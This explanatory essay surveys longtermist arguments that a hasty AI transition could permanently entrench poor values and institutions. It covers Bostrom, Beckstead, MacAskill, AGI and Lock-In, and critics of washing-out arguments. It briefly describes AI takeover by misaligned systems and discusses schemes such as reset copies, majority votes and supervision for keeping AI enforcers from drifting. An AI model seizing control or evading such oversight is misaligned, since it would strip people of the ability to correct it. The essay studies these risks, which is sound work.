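# Haste in the AI transition and the risk of permanently fixing poor values

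## The argument that a rushed AI transition could fix poor values for good

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. The AI transition is the period when people build AGI and more capable systems, and those systems come to do most economic, military and scientific work. Some philosophers who study the very long-run future think that, apart from the risk of human extinction, a fast transition carries the risk that people will hurriedly settle on poor values and institutions, which will then become permanent.

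Suppose the transition avoids the harms people usually worry about, so that AI systems obey their owners and nobody dies. Over a few hurried years, a handful of governments and companies write the rules that seem necessary, covering who may claim the resources of other star systems, whether digital minds can own property or are themselves property, and who may amend the rules later. Each party signs early because it fears that a rival will act first. They then tell their AI systems to enforce the rules, and the systems do so faithfully. A billion years later, the same rules govern every settled star system. The inhabitants may well be richer and healthier than anyone alive today. But if the drafters were wrong about digital minds, for example, most of the beings who ever live will have lived under that mistake, and nobody will have had the power to correct it after the first few years.

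### Longtermism, lock-in and trajectory change

The case matters most to longtermists, who give great moral weight to effects on the long-run future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a demanding version of this view, which holds that the most important thing about today's most important decisions is their long-term effects. Beckstead (2013) set out the reasoning earlier in his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some things people can do now would change that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and he counted an expected improvement of one millionth as enough. He concluded that what matters most, from a global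 perspective, is doing what is best for the path that our descendants follow. He called his arguments highly speculative and did not claim great confidence in this conclusion.

Longtermists first applied this reasoning to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, as distinct from whether civilisation survives. Beckstead used the term more widely and treated an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. He distinguished trajectory changes from actions that only speed things up. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the main effect of his work was to bring electric light forward. By contrast, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote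 is now hard to amend.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of civilisation. People could lock in good institutions as well as bad ones. In general, if people today could fix a future problem, people in the future could fix it too. But Beckstead argued that values are a special worry, because people whose values have changed may not agree that there is a problem to fix.

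Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity's situation at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between the old and new curves is the value of changing the trajectory. A ten-year delay shifts the curve ten years to the right. If humanity's end date stays the same, the loss is a strip of area ten years wide. Permanently worse values, by contrast, lower the curve along its whole length.

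### Bostrom on delay and safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared delay with permanent loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), well before AGI looked close. He observed that stars are burning with their energy going unused, though an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives with it. Every year of delay in reaching the necessary technology therefore wastes resources that nobody can get back. This looks like an argument for haste, especially for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being. Bostrom thought it would also move anyone who believes that a significant part of the good adds up across people and does not shrink too steeply with time.

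He then drew the opposite lesson, that a utilitarian who has to choose between speed and safety should always choose safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, whereas never settling space would lose nearly all of it. Even a slight improvement in the chance of eventual success therefore outweighs a long wait.

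Bostrom allowed an exception for the person-affecting view, under which outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating more people is not in itself a benefit. Someone with that view has to care whether people now alive will survive long enough to enjoy advanced technology, and so must weigh their deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

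Bostrom coined the phrase in his title, "astronomical waste", to mean the value lost through delay. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, now often use it to mean the value lost if expansion into space fails or is flawed, as the wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

Bostrom summed up safety as the probability that colonisation will eventually occur. In the case of the hurried rules, colonisation does occur, peacefully and on schedule, so his definition doesn't count the outcome as a failure of safety. His reasoning about delay still applies if a permanently worse civilisation can be a loss on roughly the same scale as one that never exists.

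### The premises

The steps of the argument come from several works. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Advanced AI makes it possible to keep a set of values or institutions in force for as long as civilisation lasts.
2. Civilisation will expand into space and carry its early arrangements with it.
3. A faster AI transition makes it more likely that the arrangements which become permanent are poor ones.
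4. Futures in which civilisation survives differ greatly in value, depending on which values and institutions prevail.
5. The cost of delaying the benefits of advanced AI is small compared with the cost of a permanently worse future.
6. Slowing the transition does not do the same kind of harm, by making other poor arrangements permanent.

If all six hold, anyone who gives real weight to the long-run future has a strong reason to prefer a slower transition, even if they expect no extinction and no AI revolt.

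A critic can first question whether poor values would be permanent. Past empires have collapsed along with their laws, and hurried rules about digital minds might do the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, uses the name "persistence skepticism" for the general claim that the effects of everything short of extinction, including world wars and global dictatorships, eventually fade. The article rejects this claim, arguing that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If the claim is true, a rushed transition might still do centuries of damage, but later generations would recover. The scale of the harm also depends on expansion into space, because rules that stayed on Earth would affect only a tiny share of the lives that the accessible universe could support.

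Some set of values might become permanent whenever AGI arrives, whether the transition takes three years or fifty. Haste does harm only if a short transition tends to produce a worse set than a long one. One reason to expect this is that people with longer to deliberate can notice more of their mistakes before a decision becomes irreversible. But bad actors would also have longer to organise, so the argument needs evidence about what people would do with the extra years.

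Another doubt is whether surviving civilisations would differ much in value. Any reasonably decent society might keep learning until it reaches something close to the best possible state, in which case the hurried rules would only delay it. Or a rich, peaceful society that keeps a few bad rules might already have most of the value that any future could have, so keeping those rules would lose little.

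Accelerationists, who want advanced AI sooner, emphasize the harm done by delay. People die every day of diseases that better technology might cure, and on a person-affecting view those deaths may count for more than anything that happens in a distant galaxy. Slowing AI down would also require someone to enforce it, and an authority strong enough to hold back AI everywhere could itself become a poor institution that nobody can remove.

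Someone who accepts all six premises can still choose between remedies. *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes changing when lock-in happens, for example through international limits on computing power, from improving what gets locked in, for example by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. The premises favour a slower transition, but they do not establish that an extra decade would do more good than better rules written without any delay.

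### How the concern widened

In the late twentieth century, fear of nuclear winter led scientists and philosophers to think about human extinction in general. Bostrom's concept of existential risk widened the field to include catastrophes that people survive. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes into classes, one of which, flawed realisation, resembles a rushed AI transition that permanently fixes poor values. In a flawed realisation, a civilisation reaches technological maturity, meaning it has developed nearly every possible important technology, but in a form that is dismally bad and beyond repair.

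As a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, the same article recommended maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead's dissertation, from the same year, loosened that rule by pointing out that other actions might, like reducing existential risk, make the whole future better by some fraction in expectation. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, for example, could have small but lasting effects on social norms and political systems, even if it did not change the chance of survival. Beckstead compared these effects with path dependence in the social sciences, where an early and partly accidental choice becomes hard to reverse. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, though he had in mind effects that last far longer.

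Beckstead doubted that anyone could aim at these changes with much precision. Nobody could have foreseen the long influence of Jesus's life, and even when the US Constitution was being framed and the stakes were plainly high, it would have been hard to know which measures to take. He therefore leaned towards broad measures such as better education and better political systems. AI offers a more definite target if it really does bring a short period in which people settle many things at once. Beckstead said in an online discussion that he had given a talk recommending that AI be classed under long-term "path dependence/lock in" rather than global catastrophic risk.

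Bostrom answered the general point in a reply to Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He suggested, in support of that picture, that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. He conceded that the concept is a less useful guide if likely futures are spread more evenly between good and bad. Much of the later dispute is about which of these pictures is closer to the truth.

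Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wider public. Ord counted an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but he gave the highest priority to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treated improving society's values as a way to help the long-run future, distinct from ensuring survival, and warned that AGI could lock values in.

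The idea has since become more central to longtermist writing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) divides the ways of improving the future into "Surviving", which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", which means making the future better if that loss does not happen. He thinks work on the two is of broadly similar priority and is unsure whether Flourishing ranks higher, mainly because it is less clear that anyone can do much to promote it. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes replacing the maxim of minimising existential risk with "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur."

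### Extinction and AI takeover

In an AI takeover, systems with goals that their makers did not intend seize control from humans. The case of the hurried rules assumes instead that alignment has largely succeeded, and that humans keep control but use it badly. Alignment research lowers the chance of a takeover, but it does not by itself make anyone's instructions wiser, and an obedient system will enforce a foolish constitution as reliably as a good one.

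This harm is harder to distinguish from existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. A permanent global tyranny would be one, and so would a future of almost no value in which a misaligned AI keeps some humans alive as people keep giant pandas. The worst outcomes of a rushed transition therefore already count as existential catastrophes. It is less clear whether a civilisation that permanently loses half of its potential value would count, because people can disagree about whether such a loss is "drastic".

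*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a way to keep the two kinds of effect apart. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K the expected value of the future on that condition, or value given survival. Write P₀ and K₀ for the baseline, in which one does nothing useful, and P₁ and K₁ for the situation after some action. If a future with a catastrophe counts as zero, the action changes expected value by P₁K₁ − P₀K₀, which is the same as

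(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand part is the gain or loss from changing the chance of catastrophe. The right-hand part is the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. If the hurried rules are bad but not catastrophic, haste leaves P unchanged, so the left-hand part is zero and all the harm comes from the fall in K.

An action can also improve one part while worsening the other. The article describes a future in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut that risk from 1% to zero. The same government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If K₀ is 100 and there are no other risks, the added safety raises expected value by 1 and the worse society lowers it by 5, for a net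 loss of 4. Someone who considered only the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would still create the government.

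## How values and institutions could become permanent after advanced AI

Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. When she died in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth I took the throne and soon outlawed the Mass. Elizabeth also penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services and executed scores of Catholics. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) cites both queens as examples of how commonly rulers try to entrench one set of beliefs.

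Other regimes have had the same weakness and several more. Rulers die, and they cannot choose exactly what their heirs will value. They also depend on officials and soldiers who have other goals, such as status or their own survival. New technology shifts power towards people outside the old order, droughts and epidemics weaken it, and foreign armies can end it. Anyone who expects a hurried set of rules to last a billion years has to explain why similar problems would not end those rules too.

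AGI could remove several of these causes of change. A digital mind does not age, an AI official need not have ambitions of its own, and a society that has already invented nearly everything faces few surprises from new inventions. Two other causes, foreign rivals and the people in charge changing their minds, would be harder to remove.

### Storing values and enforcing them

For some time, the claim that AGI allows lock-in had little detailed argument behind it. Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in the case he makes on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could be the most important century in history. He described his writing on it as "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report to support it, only a link to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. An unfinished report by Riedel later became part of a fuller treatment.

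*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years. It defines lock-in as a significant drop in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors could end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. Society can still change in other ways. For example, a constitution that guaranteed elections forever would lock in elections without determining who won them.

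The paper argues that people could stabilise many features of society in many different forms, so that early events decide which form lasts. It contrasts this with other pictures of the far future. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years, evolution might push intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection might lead everyone to the same goal. In each case, the outcome would be more or less settled already. It is also possible that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do in the following thousand years.

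To keep a value in force for a million years, an institution needs a reliable record of what the value is. If that record is a written text, later readers must decide what it means in cases its drafters never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind and consult it about such cases. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain) or a newly designed AI that gives mostly unambiguous judgements about new situations. Its values could be almost anything, from a rule that civilisation must make decisions democratically to a duty to revere one religion.

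Computers make errors too, and Trammell, a commenter on the paper, asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error. Finnveden's rough calculation started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which gives a single unprotected bit only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. In his scheme, the computer keeps several copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value, so an error becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With three copies, the daily chance of this is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², which would still leave something like a million errors in the petabyte. With five copies, it falls to about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving. To allow for earthquakes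 and careless deletion, Finnveden then proposed keeping five copies at each of five sites, or 25 times the original storage. The scheme needs a functioning civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware. If he is right, a regime could avoid being ended by copying errors, though it might still end for other reasons.

Someone also has to act on the record, and until now only humans could. AGI could do every task an institution needs to survive. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why aligned AI systems might be more dependable than human officials. Developers could make them pursue one goal more single-mindedly than people do. They could also test the systems in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones built to bring out bad behaviour, and might be able to read their thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align such systems,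 but suspect that people could find an adequate solution with enough time and effort. If people fail and keep building more capable systems anyway, misaligned AI may end up in control, which is a different danger from the one discussed here.

MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or coalition might use these tools to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, and build its military and police robots to obey the text and refer disputes to that AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. Periodically, it would load the original version to check that the systems in use still had their original goals after further learning. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two countries could similarly bind each other to a treaty if each could verify that the other's enforcement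 systems would obey it.

These checks matter because an AI system that learns may change what it values. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, any of which new experience can shift, and AGI may turn out to be similar. If so, the institution couldn't preserve the system's values just by protecting a separate file of goals. For an unfamiliar or important decision, *AGI and Lock-In* therefore suggests starting up a completely reset system, which has had no chance to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know to judge the case. How it learns those facts might sway its judgement, so the institution could start several copies, brief them differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and then have them all discuss what to do. The institution could frequently reset systems with routine jobs to a well-tested state. Where a job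 requires long experience, more recently reset systems could supervise the experienced one. They might not be able to judge its every action, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

The institution could also put a question to many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. As with redundant copies of stored bits, this works because independent errors rarely coincide, but it can't correct a mistake that all the systems share. When the right answer stays unclear, the authors suggest that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its AI systems away from whatever unsettles them and accept a merely tolerable decision. At the extreme, it could forbid all reasoning that might lead to drift, which would halt philosophy or even technological progress. Halting technological progress has its own dangers, since a society that stopped inventing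 too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Given these options, the authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to eliminate.

In considering external threats, the paper assumes an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time, and wants to keep it. Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy. Human opponents would face loyal AI systems that far outnumbered them, and surveillance would be cheap. The institution might only need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding an institution of similar strength or leaving to settle empty parts of space. The remaining threats are alien civilisations,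 the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and any physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

The claim about millions of years depends heavily on an explicit assumption of dominance. It applies if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. MacAskill adds that a single country could do the same within its own borders, but its arrangements would last only if it later became dominant or could keep a share of world power.

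### How stability could come without a plan

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss whether such permanence is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. They also accept that most people might reach fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case the future would depend less on who acted first.

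However, lock-in may not require anyone to cause it deliberately. The authors suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default given technological maturity, human immortality, cheap ways to align AI with any goal, and AI systems that are equally capable whatever their final goals. Most of MacAskill's further mechanisms also work without anyone writing a permanent constitution.

The end of ageing could help make values and institutions permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin being able, in the 1950s, to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference such a regime could have lasted indefinitely. Medicine that stopped biological ageing would have a similar but less extreme effect, since the people who held power during the AI transition might still hold it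 millions of years later. It would also give rulers a self-interested reason to care what happens in five hundred years, where they now need an ideological one.

People who chose to die could still pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers will choose, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator who designed the population would not need to spy on it, because the subjects would sincerely approve of the regime. Values could also become fixed this way in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could together end it without intending to, by each making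 new minds that share the decent opinions of the day.

Adults could also make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. At present people can change what they want only clumsily, for instance by choosing different friends. A digital person could edit the code or neural weights underlying their preferences, and neuroscience might one day offer something similar to biological people. A zealot might choose to be so certain of a religion that no evidence could change their mind. Ordinary people might come under social pressure to give themselves a permanent horror of views that their community condemns. Some preferences would also be self-perpetuating. Someone who chose to obey a particular teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would never have a reason to undo the choice. These changes would matter for the long run if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

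At technological maturity, new inventions would no longer cause upheavals, and better forecasting would help rulers avoid some of the mistakes that have led others to lose power. If one country or group dominated the world, it would also face no foreign competition. A fast transition may make such dominance more likely, since a small lead could quickly become decisive. Many powers could instead each keep what they had if defence became much easier than attack, as it may be between star systems.

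A reader's comment on MacAskill's forum summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, gives a shorter argument that doesn't depend on any of these devices. Technological, economic and demographic change cause much of the change in values and institutions. After an intelligence explosion and expansion into space, they will happen much more slowly, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This seems plausible, but it isn't enough to support the argument about haste, because over a billion years even very slow change can take a society a long way from where it began.

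MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", partly because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change their society at any time but keep choosing not to. He uses the new term for an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. For example, if either the US or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, its government might change greatly over the following ages, but which country had come to dominate could still make a lasting difference to how well things went.

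### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks the decisive moment could come before anyone has built this machinery. In his example, the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find ways to make another 20 years very likely, and during those 20 they do the same for another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. At each stage the leaders need only enough power to prepare for a longer one, so they never need a device that guarantees power for a billion years.

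If a leader's first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 27 terms add up to more than a billion years. Leaders who ran a 10% risk of losing power in each term would have about a 6% chance of lasting that long, and leaders who ran a 1% risk would have about a 76% chance. By contrast, a regime that faced a 1% risk in every decade would almost certainly fall within ten thousand years. The idea therefore depends on whether rulers can keep lengthening their terms without increasing the risk in each one. MacAskill points to recent leaders in Russia, Hungary, Turkey and elsewhere who have entrenched themselves, but these cases are evidence only about the earliest terms.

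Entrenchment can also deepen over time, as Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* explains. A group might at first secure only its own position and later start fixing particular laws or values, or the whole world might agree to a few minimal norms that gradually lead to many more. A bad lock-in could therefore happen without anyone planning it from the start. The essay also describes a benign version, in which a short pause for reflection leads decision-makers to take a longer one.

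MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have steered the very long-run future in a direction they would have liked. This would be the case if the US developed superintelligence first and then built AGI-enforced institutions on their liberal values, which have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. Beckstead's doubt that anyone in 1787 could have aimed at such an effect with much precision still applies.

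He also puts a number on his view. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If V is the value of the future, today's variance divides as follows:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | events to 2100)] + Var(E[V | events to 2100]).

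Here E[Var(V | events to 2100)] is the average uncertainty that will remain in 2100, and Var(E[V | events to 2100]) is the part that this century's events will resolve. MacAskill in effect puts the resolved part at a third of the total. He attributes most of that third to things other than extinction and AI takeover, so by his estimate they resolve at least a sixth of the total. This is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model. It leaves two thirds of the variance unresolved at the end of the century, which is a more modest claim than some of his language about the coming decades suggests.

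He supports the estimate partly by arguing that AGI will probably arrive in time. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. He also argues that people who can entrench themselves usually try. Many would even feel a duty to do so, since leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists, or whoever else they most fear, will one day take over.

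### Whether the effects would wash out

Critics of longtermism often object that the effects of present actions will wash out over long enough periods. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, distinguishes two ways this could happen. In what he calls rapid diminution, the probability of a long-run effect falls so fast as the effect gets larger that very large effects add almost nothing to an action's expected value. In washing out proper, an action may well have large effects, but good and bad ones are nearly equally likely and mostly cancel in expectation.

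One argument for rapid diminution, the idea that the effects of events fade quickly, comes from persistence studies, in which economists look for historical events with lasting effects. They have found surprisingly few. Half a century after American bombing, the worst-hit areas of Japan and Vietnam did not differ statistically significantly from the least-hit areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some apparent exceptions, such as an influence of the African slave trade on social trust in the regions that suffered most, but other scholars dispute many of these findings.

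MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. This is a fair reply to the persistence studies, which describe a world where every ruler died and every official was human. They are good evidence about the effects of ordinary actions in such a world, but weak evidence about what would happen if those conditions ended. Thorstad argues only that longtermism holds in fewer decisions than its supporters think, and he accepts that some actions have a nontrivial probability of making a lasting difference to the future.

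The reply is much weaker against the objection that good and bad effects might cancel out. Thorstad observes that the Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, yet it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better. A constitution that lasted for ever might be just as hard to judge in advance. MacAskill's case is strongest for dictatorship, which he thinks is predictably bad because the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to answer an opposing argument. It is less clear that anyone could predict the value of a treaty among reasonably decent governments.

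MacAskill also argues that people who raise this objection cannot easily make an exception for extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, extinction would leave the region permanently empty only about a quarter of the time, and would otherwise change who lived there. AI takeover, too, would probably replace one civilisation with another. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction or AI takeover matters for the long run therefore usually has to believe that some civilisations would be predictably better than others. A person who believes that cannot easily dismiss all other comparisons between possible futures as hopeless.

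In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel goes further than most critics and argues that no one can justifiably expect to influence events a billion years from now. A present action can make a difference then, he argues, only if an unbroken chain of causes connects the two. If the chain has even a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the odds of its lasting a billion years are less than one in 10 to the power of a million. He then makes generous assumptions about lock-in. Suppose humanity nearly eliminated existential risk and locked in good values, leaving only a 1% chance per million years of extinction or of the good intentions washing out. The chance of those intentions surviving a billion years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

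The calculation is correct, but Schwitzgebel assumes that the risk of a break stays constant for ever. *AGI and Lock-In* describes ways to reduce it. If archives, reset copies and surveillance cut the risk to 1% per billion years, the same formula gives a 99% chance of lasting a billion years. Neither risk figure comes from measurement. Schwitzgebel does not show that a risk of 1% per million years would always remain, and *AGI and Lock-In* can propose safeguards only against foreseen threats. Schwitzgebel also worries that rigid systems might be unable to respond to problems that nobody foresaw, and he thinks it unlikely that people today could permanently bind descendants as creative and intelligent as longtermists hope for. This second objection would be weaker if the descendants were designed, since their makers could choose how independent they were.

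Competition could also change values. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a newsletter summary of MacAskill's essay, asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection would shape the future much as it has shaped life on Earth. Trammell suggested that a civilisation that devotes 24 of every 25 units of storage to redundancy may lose out to rivals that take more risk with their values. Finnveden answered that the precautions would take few resources if they covered only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also thought that random errors might tend to split a civilisation into factions that a unified enemy could easily conquer, so competition could favour the careful. Without a single dominant power or very strong defences, it is unclear whether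 selection would preserve the original values or replace them.

### Flawed reasoning and moral convergence

Even a civilisation with no rivals could lose its values by reasoning badly. Wei Dai, who has long written about how AI systems might handle philosophical questions, raised this in a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The civilisation makes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds a convincing argument for a new design that would yield twice the pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in how the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new design produces something else. The archives still hold a perfect copy of the original goal, but a vote among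 the AI systems would not help because the flaw is widespread.

A narrower goal, such as making as much as possible of one exact design of hedonium, would not solve the problem. The design might be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to pursue the goal. For example, an AI might wrongly conclude that it should take part in acausal trade, a supposed kind of bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. Dai was not sure how to build a filter that reliably blocked all such arguments. He also doubted that a civilisation could stop doing philosophy but keep technology, since using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions about it.

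Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that it is an open question how reliably a civilisation that wants to go on thinking about its values will reason about them. His paper claims only that such a civilisation could remove other sources of instability if it chose. He was fairly optimistic about civilisations that aim at the truth, because it is hard to stay wrong for ever when many open-minded people have unlimited time and resources to find the mistake. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views. On the filter, he wrote that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative" and give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he said this seemed a bad idea.

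Dai also questioned whether feasibility was the right question. He argued that if the only workable method of lock-in loses 99% of the universe's potential value, knowing this is more important than knowing that the method works. He then wondered whether this criticism was unfair, since he already thought lock-in was clearly feasible for anyone willing to make extreme sacrifices.

The need to give up philosophical inquiry does little to ease the concern about haste, because people who fix poor values may not notice or care what they are losing. Some values may also be easier to preserve than others. A crude rule that needs no further thought, such as obedience to one family, could survive a ban on philosophy quite well, but a commitment to do whatever is truly best could not, because it requires the same kind of inquiry that lets errors in.

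Finnveden and colleagues also say that all philosophically ambitious institutions might eventually behave in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. This could happen if some form of moral realism is true, so that there are moral facts to discover. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents in a very large universe have reason to help others with different values, because their own choice to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. They concede that their claim about stabilising many different sets of values would then be false for these institutions. It would hold only for institutions that refused to conduct some philosophical investigations, which they hope would be uncommon. In that case, hurried rules about digital minds would become permanent only where the people or systems enforcing them also discouraged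 anyone from asking whether the rules were right.

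## How space settlement could spread an early arrangement and keep it in place

Nearly everything a spacefaring civilisation could use lies outside the solar system. The Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, and *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes from here could reach up to four billion other galaxies. Nobody owns any of this yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that how people divide it among countries, companies or individuals could therefore shape the future for a very long time.

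On Earth, first claims to land rarely last, because armies conquer it, heirs sell it and governments redistribute it. Star systems may be different if they are what international relations scholars call defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. The first owners could then keep their stars for as long as they liked. They might trade some or give some away, but MacAskill argues that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. The timing of that first distribution depends partly on how hard the stars are to reach.

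### The launch scheme in *Eternity in six hours*

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, by showing that even travel between galaxies is fairly easy for an advanced civilisation. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-copying machines and intelligence, and that machines will be able to take over any task people can do.

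Their scheme begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Automated equipment uses the power to mine the planet, throw the material into orbit and make it into solar collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process, this cycle would use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors would form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of satellites that captures much of a star's light.

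The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down. Each probe delivers a machine that can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg gave this machine a mass of 30 grams, noting that a one-gram acorn can already build a large structure from sunlight and soil. The machine would land on an asteroid or planet, build a new swarm and send more probes to the other stars in its galaxy. To allow for collisions with dust, the plan sends two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

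| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed | Same, with a 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
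| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times are based on a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and launchers that waste half of that power. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to their targets, which works best for the most distant galaxies. The 500-tonne figure comes from a conservative 1980 design, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit.

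MacAskill writes that "likely just minutes or hours of total solar energy" would send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond. He cites Armstrong and Sandberg for the details, so his figure isn't independent support for theirs. The figure also assumes the small payload. Launching the heavy payload would take centuries or millennia of sunlight, which is brief in cosmic terms but much too slow to be part of a hurried transition.

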